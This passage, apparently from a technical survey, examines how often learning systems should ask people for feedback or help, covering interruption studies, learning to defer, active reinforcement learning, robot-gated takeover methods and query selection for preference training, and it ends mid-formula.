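- The dynamic version used the same rule and could also forget and recall labels.

Participants were to click "Busy" only if they would not have stopped even for a message they knew to be urgent. To test the models, every version also asked two extra random questions an hour, which the table does not count:

| Version | People | Probes after one week | Probes after two weeks | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1–10) |
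|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9 | 174 | 256 | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| Uncertainty | 9 | 172 | 208 | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| Decision-theoretic | 9 | 146 | 169 | 71.0% | 6.2 |
| Dynamic | 10 | 36 | 36 | 69.8% | 4.9 |

The dynamic version used about a seventh as many probes as the random one, and its models were no less accurate. It also chose better moments, since people answered "Busy" to 47% of its probes, compared with 73% of the random ones. It used significantly fewer probes than each of the other three versions, whose counts did not differ significantly from one another. The study therefore supports forgetting and recalling more strongly than the basic calculation of costs and benefits. Kapoor and Horvitz did not report testing whether the differences in accuracy between versions were statistically significant.

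In the second week, the dynamic version almost stopped asking questions. Its average rose only from 35.9 to 36.0 probes per person, a difference of one question across all ten people. Kapoor and Horvitz attributed this to the program having already learned most of what it needed. But overconfidence or the short horizon would have produced the same pattern, and an accuracy of about 70% suggests that the program still had plenty to learn.

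Participants could not distinguish the extra test questions from the others, so their annoyance ratings covered both. At two an hour, the extra questions could add up to 160 over ten eight-hour days. Someone using the dynamic version might therefore have seen about 196 questions in total and someone using the random version about 416, a ratio of about one to two instead of one to seven. The dynamic version still annoyed people less than the other three combined, although the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). It might have been larger without the extra questions.

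A bigger problem is that the models may not have been useful. In the random group, a program that always assumed people were busy would have been right about 73% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the trained models. The study assigned a cost of $2 to treating a busy person as free and $1 to the opposite mistake. Always assuming "busy" would have lost $1 in about 27% of cases, for an average of $0.27, while the models were wrong 34.2% of the time and so must have lost an average of at least $0.34. If people in the other groups were busy equally often, always assuming "busy" would have beaten all four versions. The accuracies include mistakes from the first few days, so the models may have improved by the end. Even so, the study shows only that a program can build a similar model with far fewer questions. It doesn't show that the model was useful enough to justify asking them.

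Afterwards, 24 of the 36 survey respondents said they would rather limit the questions to a short training phase. Of the 11 who disagreed, five had used the dynamic version. A training phase appeals to users because they know when the questions will end, but the model would then go out of date as their work changed.

In the same survey, 22 people thought the training effort would be worthwhile if it led to a system that reduced interruptions. Eight of the nine with the uncertainty version agreed, but only three of the nine with the decision-theoretic version did, which had asked fewer questions and learned more accurate models. With about nine people in each group, this difference may well be chance. The groups also had different mixes of jobs. For example, four of the nine people in the random group were software developers, compared with one of the nine in the uncertainty group.

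### Labels without questions

Sometimes a program can get labels by watching what people do anyway. Horvitz called this *in-stream supervision* and described several uses in *Machine Learning, Reasoning, and Intelligence in Daily Life*. LookOut recorded whether people opened the calendar after reading an email. Priorities, a Microsoft system that ranked email by urgency, rated messages that users deleted unread as less urgent than those they read soon after arrival. Horvitz's team also tried using the delay before someone responded to a notification to measure how disruptive the interruption was.

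These labels take no attention, but they record what people did, which may differ from what they wanted. If Ana reads a lunch invitation and phones her colleague to accept, LookOut records that she had no interest in scheduling. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem with chatbots, using the example of a user who is satisfied with an answer but doesn't copy it. A program that counted every uncopied answer as a failure would learn to avoid many good ones.

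Some outputs also draw more reactions than others, whatever their quality. People may copy code because they need to paste it somewhere, while they only need to read an equally good explanation. A model trained to treat copying as a sign of quality would then learn to prefer code.

The system's choices also affect what it can observe. Microsoft gives the example of a personal chef who always offers your five favourite dishes. You may enjoy every dinner, but the chef never finds out what else you would like. To learn about other preferences, the system has to try things the user may not want, which again takes some of the user's patience.

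Priorities partly addressed these biases by letting users inspect and change the labelling rules, and review the labelled messages before training. If Ana often deletes messages from the building manager because the subject line contains all she needs, she could exempt them from the rule about unread mail. That takes a little attention, but correcting one rule can fix many labels. A program could also ask a few questions at random, as BusyBody did to test its models, and use the answers to measure how often the labels it gets without asking are wrong.

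Research on chatbots gives mixed evidence about how much such labels are worth. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took feedback from the text of users' later messages, because asking for it directly can be disruptive. Training on the content of that feedback helped models answer short questions but not longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argued that the usual tests hide some of the benefit. They compared answers revised with and without users' feedback, including on artificial problems with known solutions. Revisions that used feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but language models used as judges often chose the worse revisions. In-stream feedback may therefore be more useful than automated evaluations suggest, though it is still biased by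 who gives it and when.

### One answer for the current case and the model

When LookOut asks Ana whether she wants an appointment, her answer settles what to do with this email and also gives the program a label. The question takes her attention only once, so its net value is:

net value = value for the current case + *k* · Δ − C

Suppose her answer is expected to be worth $0.40 in handling this email and a total of $1.00 in improving later predictions, and the question costs her $1.30. Neither benefit alone would justify the question, but together they are worth $1.40, so LookOut should ask. A program that compared each benefit with the cost separately would miss some worthwhile questions.

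Attenberg and Provost, in *Online Active Inference and Learning*, studied a case where one answer has several uses. Their system kept advertisements off objectionable web pages. A human label for a page settles how to treat it now and whenever it appears again, and also helps train the model. They scored each page by:

U(*x*) = φ(*x*) · L(*x*) − *q*(*x*)

φ(*x*) is how often the page should appear during the budget period, L(*x*) is the expected loss each time if the model decides, and *q*(*x*) is the price of a label. For example, a page with an expected loss of a tenth of a cent per view and 5,000 expected views is worth labelling for anything up to $5. The system bought a label when the score passed a threshold, which it set so that the budget would last the period.

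The score leaves out the label's value for training. Even so, when Attenberg and Provost started with an untrained model, labels chosen by this score improved it almost as much as labels chosen by specialised active-learning methods, and the total loss was lower. They considered this result suggestive rather than conclusive, and they assumed that human labels arrive instantly and are always right.

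The current case and the model can instead compete for the same budget. Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Breaking Boundaries* (2009), considered a doctor whose patient has had only some of the possible tests, and whose diagnostic model comes from incomplete records of earlier patients. The doctor could order another test for the patient or have someone fill a gap in the records. Kapoor and Horvitz ranked all the missing items by a *return on information*:

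ROI(*d*) = [H(*t*) − expected H(*t*) after learning *d*] / C(*d*)

H(*t*) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the present patient's diagnosis, and C(*d*) is the cost of finding out item *d*. If completing an old record would reduce the uncertainty as much as a painful test would, and has a lower C(*d*), the program should recommend completing the record. The completed record may also help with later patients, and the calculation can include this benefit by summing the gains across several cases.

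Kapoor and Horvitz tested this on artificial data, 48 lymph-node cases and the voting records of members of the US Congress. Choosing from both sources generally gave higher accuracy than using the same budget on only one. On the lymph-node cases, using the whole budget for new observations about the current case did worse than choosing items at random, because the labels in the training records were so informative.

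ROI is a ratio, so information and cost can be in different units. But the ranking alone does not determine when a program should stop, and it favours reducing uncertainty even when the answer would not change the treatment.

Systems that pay workers for labels also have to balance present and future benefits. *On-the-Job Learning with Bayesian Decision Theory* (Werling, Chaganty and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that started with no training examples and sent questions to online workers in real time where its model was unsure. The system relied on the workers less as it improved. In *Lifelong Learning for Acquiring the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz weighed workers' pay against better results on current tasks and better models for later ones, over the whole life of a system.

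### Deferring to an expert

More labels will not always make a model good enough. A person may know something about a case that the program cannot observe, such as what a patient said in the consulting room. In *learning to defer*, a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that if all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the program should defer when:

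P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ P(most likely class | *x*)

The left side is the chance that the expert is right about case *x*. The right side is the chance that the program's best guess is right. If consulting the expert has a cost *c*, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, the program should subtract *c* from the left side.

Suppose a model is 60% sure that a noisy voicemail is urgent, and a human listener judges such recordings correctly 95% of the time. If *c* is 0.2, the program should defer, because 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, which is higher than the model's 0.60. If the recording is so bad that the listener would be right only 55% of the time, the program should decide for itself, even though it is very unsure. Older methods for *rejecting* difficult cases used a fixed penalty and handed over every case where the model's confidence fell below 1 − *c*, regardless of whether a person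 would do better.

Without a penalty for calling the expert, a deferral rule sends them every case on which they are even slightly better than the model, which could use up most of their day. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) therefore treats this penalty, *c*, separately from the loss due to the expert's mistakes. A program with an existing classifier should defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than *c*.

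Mozannar and Sontag trained the classifier and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as an extra class. If *s*(*y*) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and *s*(defer) the probability it gives to deferring, the training loss for each example is:

loss = −log *s*(*y*) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] · log *s*(defer)

When the expert was wrong, only the first term counts, so training pushes the model towards the correct answer. When the expert was right, training also rewards deferring. A simple model can then focus on the cases where the expert is weak. Mozannar and Sontag gave an example with two groups of cases, in which the expert was perfect on the larger group. A simple classifier trained alone would fit both groups badly. If it was trained together with the deferral rule, it could learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

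The expert's chance of being right can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly identified 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. At those rates, a model with a 77% chance of being right about a healthy scan should defer to the radiologist early in the morning and classify the scan itself late in the morning.

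Mou and colleagues built a system that estimates an expert's current reliability from whether their recent answers were correct. On everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed versions that ignored time. The experts were simulated, though their accuracy on the everyday images followed the records of real annotators.

In practice, such a system can check the expert's accuracy only on cases it has deferred. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it has to either estimate from patterns in its training data when the radiologist has recovered, or send them a case to find out.

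## How often should a system that learns by acting ask for feedback or help?

Ana's answers to BusyBody improved its predictions but did not affect the situations it faced next. A robot that drops a part, however, has to work around it. When each action shapes the situations that follow, one answer can change many later actions, so the answer's value depends on how many actions remain.

### Paying to see the reward

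In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions and receives a reward after each one, a number that measures how good the result was. Standard methods treat the reward as free, although a person may have to spend time supplying it. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, work they first presented at a 2016 workshop, added that cost to the problem. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also whether to pay a cost *c* to see the reward. It tries to maximise:

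total = Σ (*r*ₜ − *c* · *q*ₜ)

*r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *q*ₜ is 1 if the agent accepts a penalty to see it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward counts towards the total either way.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the two treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient. If the treatments look almost equally good after 200 patients, another evaluation may not be worth the money. Rewards have to count even when the system doesn't observe them, because patients get better or worse whether or not a doctor evaluates them.

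Suppose Ana's phone summarises her missed calls every evening. A short summary is always worth 6 points to her. A long one is worth either 9 or 1, depending on her taste, and the phone assigns each value a probability of one half. The effort of rating a summary subtracts 5 points, and one rating of a long summary would show which value is correct.

If the phone never asks, it should always send short summaries, which are worth 6 points, because long ones are worth only 5 on average. If it sent a long one without asking, it would lose a point on average and the phone would learn nothing. If it sends a long one on the first evening and asks, that evening is worth 0 points on average, which is 5 for the summary minus 5 for asking. On every later evening it can send the better kind, which is worth 9 or 6 points with equal probability, or 7.5 on average.

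| Evenings left | Never ask | Ask on the first evening | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 15 | −3 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 120 | 142.5 | 22.5 |

With *n* evenings left, the gain is 1.5(*n* − 1) − 1 − *c*. The same question is therefore not worth Ana's time with three evenings left but well worth it with 20. Even with 20, the phone should not ask if *c*, the burden on her of giving a rating, is more than 27.5 points.

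Each evening the phone delays asking reduces the gain by 1.5 points, so it should ask immediately or not at all. Krueger and colleagues made the general argument for repeated choices among fixed options. If asking isn't worthwhile now, the agent will know no more at the next step and have fewer choices left to make, so asking will be worth even less. The best agent therefore requests all its observations at the start.

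That argument assumes that asking is always equally burdensome and that the value of each option does not change. If Ana is busy on the first evening and free on the second, the phone may do better to wait until the second to ask. If her taste changes in the spring, a phone that has stopped asking will not detect the change.

### Estimating the long-run value

One rating was enough for Ana's phone, but most answers are noisy samples, and the agent has to plan for every combination of results it might see. If each of *K* options can succeed or fail, the agent must count successes and failures separately for each option, which makes 2*K* counts. Over *n* choices, the number of situations to plan for grows roughly as *n*^(2*K*). That is about 1.6 billion for two options and 200 choices, and about 10^48 for six options and 10,000 choices.

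The one-step value-of-information formula is far easier to compute, but it misses answers that are worth getting only together, as in the steakhouse example, so the agent can stop gathering information much too early. For example, if one option has succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and another in 10 of 20, no single further result would change which looks better, but 10 or 20 more might.

Standard ways of encouraging exploration fail too. Many reinforcement-learning methods treat uncertain options as good, which leads the agent to try them. But an agent that acts as though it already knew the rewards has no reason to give anything up to see them.

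Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed a rule of thumb, the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent estimates *m*, the number of observations it would take for the second-best option to overtake the leader, and pays only if:

*c* · *m* < α · (expected loss from committing to the leader now)

The designer sets α, which controls how readily the agent asks for feedback. If α is 1, each request deducts 2 points, and the agent estimates that it needs eight observations, it asks when committing now would lose more than 16 points over the remaining choices. In simulations with 10,000 choices, this rule came close to its rivals but never beat them, though its performance suffered less when the researchers changed the deduction.

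When actions lead to new situations, an agent can also ask fewer questions by not asking about rewards it will receive whatever it does. Every game of chess begins from the same board, so rating that board doesn't help a player choose a move. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated corridor with a fork at the end, where only the last two positions were worth asking about. Methods that estimated the value of each answer separately did well there. In another simulated environment, these methods collected more reward than a simpler method but asked so many questions that they did worse overall.

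Schulze and Evans instead had the agent simulate many possible futures, with and without observing the outcomes of its actions. They tested their program, BAMCP++, on two options that succeeded 20% and 80% of the time, with 0.5 deducted from its score for each observation. It came close to the best possible result when it had more than 15 trials, but with fewer it observed too rarely. Its starting beliefs, which gave each option a 0.5 chance of success, justified observing with far fewer trials. Seeing one success would raise the estimate for that option to 0.75, and after a failure the agent could switch to the other option at 0.5. One observation would therefore gain an average of 0.125 on each later trial, which outweighs the 0.5 deduction when there are more than five trials in all.

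The simulations missed this because asking helps only if the agent then acts on the answer, and in most simulated futures the agent made mistakes afterwards. With 15 trials, the program still rated not asking as the better choice after 100,000 simulations.

BAMCP++ did not always beat a much cruder rule called First-N, which asks for feedback the first *N* times the agent takes each action in each situation. Schulze and Evans compared both with the mind-changing heuristic. On 25 random environments, BAMCP++ scored 60.2 on average, First-N 55.7 and the heuristic 48.5. On forked paths, BAMCP++ usually scored higher than First-N when the agent travelled them 30 times, but First-N did better when it travelled them 50 times. In the largest of these tests, First-N scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ 32.9. A longer future gives an agent more time to make up for what it loses by asking pointless questions, and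 it also makes planning harder. First-N had another advantage in these tests because all the rewards were about equally noisy, so one value of *N* suited them all.

### Choosing which rewards to ask about

An agent can also ask fewer questions by exploring first. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), the agent explores without seeing any rewards. It then selects the actions that its remaining plausible reward functions disagree about most, and asks a teacher in a single batch whether each was good or bad. In a small simulation, this method needed about 70 answers to come within 0.02 of the best possible performance, while a passive version that did not select its questions this way needed about 200.

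Kong and Yang also proved that the number of questions need not grow as the designer demands better performance. Every action in their model is either good or bad, so once the agent has classified them all correctly, the teacher has nothing to add, and any further improvement comes from more exploration. Kong and Yang's limit on the number of questions does depend on the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher is right with probability at least 0.5 + Δ, the limit is proportional to 1/Δ². By that formula, a teacher who is right 55% of the time may have to answer 36 times as many questions as one who is right 80% of the time.

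This saves the teacher time but requires the agent to take many steps. In one simulation, the agent took about 2,000 steps and asked about 150 questions. Extra steps matter little in a simulator, but a real robot that explores without feedback can break things.

### Robots that request a takeover

A robot that is about to fail needs a person to take the controls. Taking over rescues the current attempt and gives the robot a demonstration to learn from. In *human-gated* methods, such as HG-DAgger, a supervisor watches the robot and decides when to step in. One person can't watch a whole fleet that closely, so in *robot-gated* methods the robot decides when to ask for help.

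*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has a robot ask for help when its situation is novel or risky. To estimate novelty, the method trains several control programs on different samples of the supervisor's demonstrations and measures how much their proposed actions differ. A large difference suggests that the demonstrations don't cover the situation. Risk is one minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task from its current state. A robot lowering a ring over a peg may have seen the situation many times and still be likely to jam the ring.

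The supervisor sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot should request help. For a budget of 1%, the method sets separate thresholds for novelty and risk so that only the top 1% of all the states the robot has visited exceed each one. Because each trigger gets the full 1%, the total can exceed the budget. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, or nearly 2% together.

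The robot takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and its estimated risk is below the median, a much stricter condition than the one for keeping control in the first place. Takeovers therefore last longer but happen less often. Hoque and colleagues wanted this because they measured the burden on the supervisor as:

burden = *C* · (*L* + *I*)

*C* is the number of takeovers, *I* is the average number of actions the supervisor performs in each, and *L* is the time spent switching to the robot and back, measured in actions. If *L* is 10, ten takeovers of five actions each have a burden of 150, while four takeovers of 20 actions each have a burden of 120, even though the supervisor performs 80 actions instead of 50. If switching took no time, the ten short takeovers would have the lower burden.

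In a test with one simulated robot, the supervisor performed about 44 actions per successful attempt with ThriftyDAgger and 13 with LazyDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 48 of 100 with LazyDAgger. Some of that difference may have come from ThriftyDAgger having more demonstrations. Removing either of ThriftyDAgger's triggers for requesting help reduced its successes to 49.

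Hoque and colleagues then had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch the robots all the time, so they could not play:

| Method | Takeovers | Supervisor's actions | Tasks completed by the robots | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
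| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest takeovers and actions, so it had the lowest burden for any value of *L*. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two. The study was small, and each run lasted only 350 time steps, so it could not show how people would feel after a full work shift of such requests.

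The method helps the robot choose good times to ask, but a person still has to decide how often it should ask. Like a threshold that users set by hand, a 1% budget implies some value for the supervisor's attention. Hoque and colleagues left the effect of changing the budget to later work.

### Newer rules for requesting help

ThriftyDAgger remains a standard example of robot-gated requests. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses it this way and points out that the method works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk.

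*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives the clearest direct comparison between ThriftyDAgger and a successor, AIM. AIM learns to predict where the expert would act differently from the robot, and requests help when the predicted disagreement is high. It also learns to recognise situations that lead to such disagreements, so the robot can ask before it makes a mistake. In a driving simulator, with expert involvement limited to 2,000 steps, cars trained with AIM succeeded in 82% of tests, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger.

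In that test, the expert was in control for 24% of the steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's advantage came from what the robot learned from each request, not from asking less often. In a simpler navigation task, AIM did better with about 400 expert steps instead of 2,000. The experts in both tasks were trained neural networks, which lose no time in switching and never get annoyed, so we can infer little from these results about the burden on a person.

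The timing of a takeover also affects how much the robot learns. If the robot calls too early, the expert spends time demonstrating things the robot can already do. If it calls too late, the demonstration may miss the part the robot needed to see. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold for calling after each takeover, based on the expert's first few actions. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the robot called too late, and the threshold falls. If the robot would have done the same as the expert, it called too early, and the threshold rises. With equal amounts of expert data, this method had higher success rates than the alternatives in most of the settings tested.

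The expert doesn't have to answer an extra question about timing. But the threshold doesn't change when the robot fails without asking for help, so a robot that rarely asks gets little evidence that it should ask more often.

Some problems need only a short answer. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) lets a robot choose between acting, asking a question and requesting a takeover. The robot predicts the results of several possible actions, and a vision-language model judges which would satisfy the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. Conformal prediction then uses earlier cases with known answers to decide how many choices to keep, so that the right one is among them with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If one action remains, the robot performs it. If several remain, it asks something like "left or right?" If only "none of the above" remains, it requests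 a takeover.

This distinguishes questions that take a person little effort from those that take a lot, which ThriftyDAgger cannot do. But like other rules based on uncertainty, it doesn't account for the stakes, so the robot may ask about a choice that hardly matters.

### Can the rate of asking fall to zero?

An agent can't rely on trial and error when a mistake could be irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can ask a mentor what they would do in its current situation. Each action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes that chance. The researchers compared the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run with the mentor's.

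They assumed that following the mentor's answer from one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even with this assumption, they proved that an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can't be safe in general. For long enough runs, there is always some environment in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes the right action in each independent of the others. Suppose there are 100 sections, a run has 10,000 steps spread evenly across them, and the agent has asked about only ten. In the other 90, it can only guess between two actions, so it will be wrong about 4,500 times. Neighbouring situations must have similar risks, which keeps the risk of catastrophe from each wrong guess small. If that risk averages 0.25%, the probability of surviving all the wrong guesses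 is 0.9975^4500, or about 1 in 78,000.

The rate of asking can fall to zero if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of possible policies (rules for choosing actions) that includes the mentor's, and that class must meet one of two conditions:

- It has a finite *VC dimension*, which means there is a limit to how many situations its policies can match with every possible combination of actions. The environment must also not concentrate its situations too heavily in any small region.
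- It has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter limit on complexity that works even if an adversary chooses each situation after seeing what the agent has done.

Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues gave an algorithm whose rate of asking and total risk beyond the mentor's both approach zero as the run gets longer. The agent keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. It occasionally asks at random to update the weights, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor has recommended the action it is about to take, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

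A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent that does nothing may be perfectly safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero. For this comparison, the mentor and the agent each act separately from the same starting point, so an agent that ruins its prospects on the first step is still compared with a mentor that did not, even if the agent does as well as it can afterwards.

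The share of steps at which the agent asks can fall very slowly. In the 2025 result, the limit on the number of questions over *T* steps grows as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the limit over a million steps is about 3% of steps if *n* is 1, 10% if *n* is 2, and 53% if *n* is 10. A practical agent might need fewer questions, but a robot's camera image has far more than ten dimensions.

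Both results also require the agent to measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no current detector can do reliably. The guarantee is also limited by how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent examples at the start, as Hoque and colleagues did with 30 demonstrations of the ring task, so that it does not have to ask about every kind of situation.

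## Does choosing questions carefully improve training from human preferences?

Asking a mentor what to do helps an agent only if the mentor knows. When nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour, people can still compare two attempts, as Ana could with her phone's draft replies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents from such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and tried to choose the most useful ones to ask about. Researchers still disagree about whether choosing them is worth the effort.

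### How comparisons train a reward model

Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. They marked which clip was better, or that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. A neural network, the reward model, assigned a reward to each moment, and these added up to a total for each clip, R₁ and R₂. The totals predicted the contractor's answer:

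P(first clip preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the two clips' totals are 2 and 1, the model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusted the network to make the answers people had given as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Meanwhile, the agent practised, using the reward model's scores as its reward, and produced new clips for people to compare.

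| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | As good or better on some games, worse on others |
| Robot doing backflips | 900 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Mostly learned |

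People took three to five seconds on average to answer each question, so each task with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of someone's time. The agents practised for far longer and received human feedback on less than 1% of what they did.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons by training three reward models on different samples of the human answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. Choosing pairs at random instead improved performance on some tasks. They called their rule a crude approximation and said the ideal would be to choose by the expected value of information. They left that to future work, citing research by Krueger and colleagues on learning when observing a reward carries a penalty.

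The timing of the comparisons had a clearer effect. If they all came from the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played the same volley over and over.

### When disagreement is only confusion

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, wrote the disagreement rule as a count of votes. If a fraction *p* of the reward models prefer the first option, then:

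disagreement = *p*(1 − *p*)

With ten models, a 10–0 vote scores 0, a 9–1 vote scores 0.09 and a 5–5 vote scores 0.25, the maximum.

Suppose Ana's phone has ten reward models and two pairs of draft replies. The first pair is a long apology and a curt "Call you at six". Five models give a 95% chance that she prefers the apology, and the other five give a 95% chance that she prefers the curt reply. The second pair is "I'll call you at six" and "I will call you at six". Five models give the first wording a 51% chance and five give it 49%. A rule based only on how evenly the models' votes split would rate the pairs as equally worth asking about, because both votes are 5–5. But Ana's answer about the first pair would show which group of models predicts her preference better, while her answer about the second would show almost nothing and might take her longer to give.

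*Information gain* separates the two cases:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is again entropy, measured here in bits, so a coin flip has entropy 1 and a certain outcome has entropy 0. The first term is high when the models together can't predict the answer, and the second is low when each model is confident.

| | Apology or curt reply | "I'll" or "I will" |
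|---|---|---|
| Vote disagreement, *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of each model's prediction | 0.29 bits | 0.9997 bits |
| Information gain | 0.71 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| Variance of the predicted probabilities | 0.20 | 0.0001 |

The last row shows a cheaper remedy, which is to measure how much the predicted probabilities vary instead of counting votes.

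In practice, the better formula did not always perform better. Shin and colleagues compared the rules on tasks where an agent learns from recorded behaviour, with a program answering the comparisons. On the five tasks they considered suitable, vote disagreement beat random choice on four, and information gain beat it on three. They write in their discussion that disagreement won on all five, but their results show random choice ahead on a traffic-merging task. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

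The researchers chose those five tasks because many standard tasks can't test a reward model. On several, an agent did about as well when they replaced every reward with the same constant, because copying the recorded behaviour was enough. If an agent does well on such a task, the rule for selecting questions may not have helped.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, used *p*(1 − *p*) differently. Their *p* is the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first option, so the score is highest when both answers are equally likely, and Ana's two pairs would again tie. Yet in their simulations, the rule needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons to rank 100 items about as accurately as a standard method did with more than 17,500 random ones. Their aim was to put a fixed list in order, and items of similar quality are the hardest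 to order. The simulations also did not include judges getting tired of close comparisons.

Like other measures of uncertainty, information gain ignores whether the answer would change what the system does. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) addresses this for agents that learn from recorded data. Its rule comes closer to the value of information by favouring questions about situations that a good agent is likely to reach. It used labels more efficiently than competing methods across a variety of tasks.

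### Near-ties or large gaps

There are two common ways to train a language model on people's answers. RLHF uses a reward model, as Christiano and colleagues' method did. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of each preferred response while lowering that of the rejected one.

Statisticians have long used optimal experimental design to choose which measurements to take. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes how to use it to choose which comparisons to ask people for. Each comparison adds to a Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the answers so far determine the reward model's parameters. A *D-optimal* design makes the region of plausible parameters as small as possible, while a *G-optimal* design reduces the largest uncertainty about any prediction. *Efficient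 Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies such a design to comparisons of an agent's behaviour, partly to reduce the work for the people answering. The review adds that annotators differ in reliability, so a system should also choose whom to ask.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, objected that these designs look only at how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose the phone estimates that one draft is better than another by 3 points, give or take 2. That is a wide range, but all of it is above zero, so the phone already knows which draft Ana prefers. For another pair, the estimate is 0.2 points, give or take 0.5, and the order is still in doubt. Zhao and Jun therefore score each pair by:

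remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|

The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the phone should ask about the second. They proved that choosing questions this way can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For 100 unrelated pairs whose differences are all 1 except for one of 0.1, a G-optimal rule needs about 10,000 labels to get every order right, while theirs needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

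This result assumes that the goal is to rank every pair of drafts correctly. Misordering two nearly equal drafts then counts as much as ranking an insulting draft above a polite one, although Ana would hardly notice the first mistake. A rule based on the value of information would weigh the two mistakes differently.

Many researchers who use DPO recommend the opposite, pairs with a large difference in quality. If two responses are about equally good, the label could go either way, and over many such pairs the pushes on the model tend to cancel out. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, made a related argument about prompts. They sampled several responses to each prompt, used a reward model to predict the preference within every pair, and calculated the variance of those predictions. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" has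 a low variance because its responses are all much alike. A question about how to hack a computer has a high one, since some responses refuse and others comply. They proved that:

size of the DPO update ≤ *C* · variance^(1/3)

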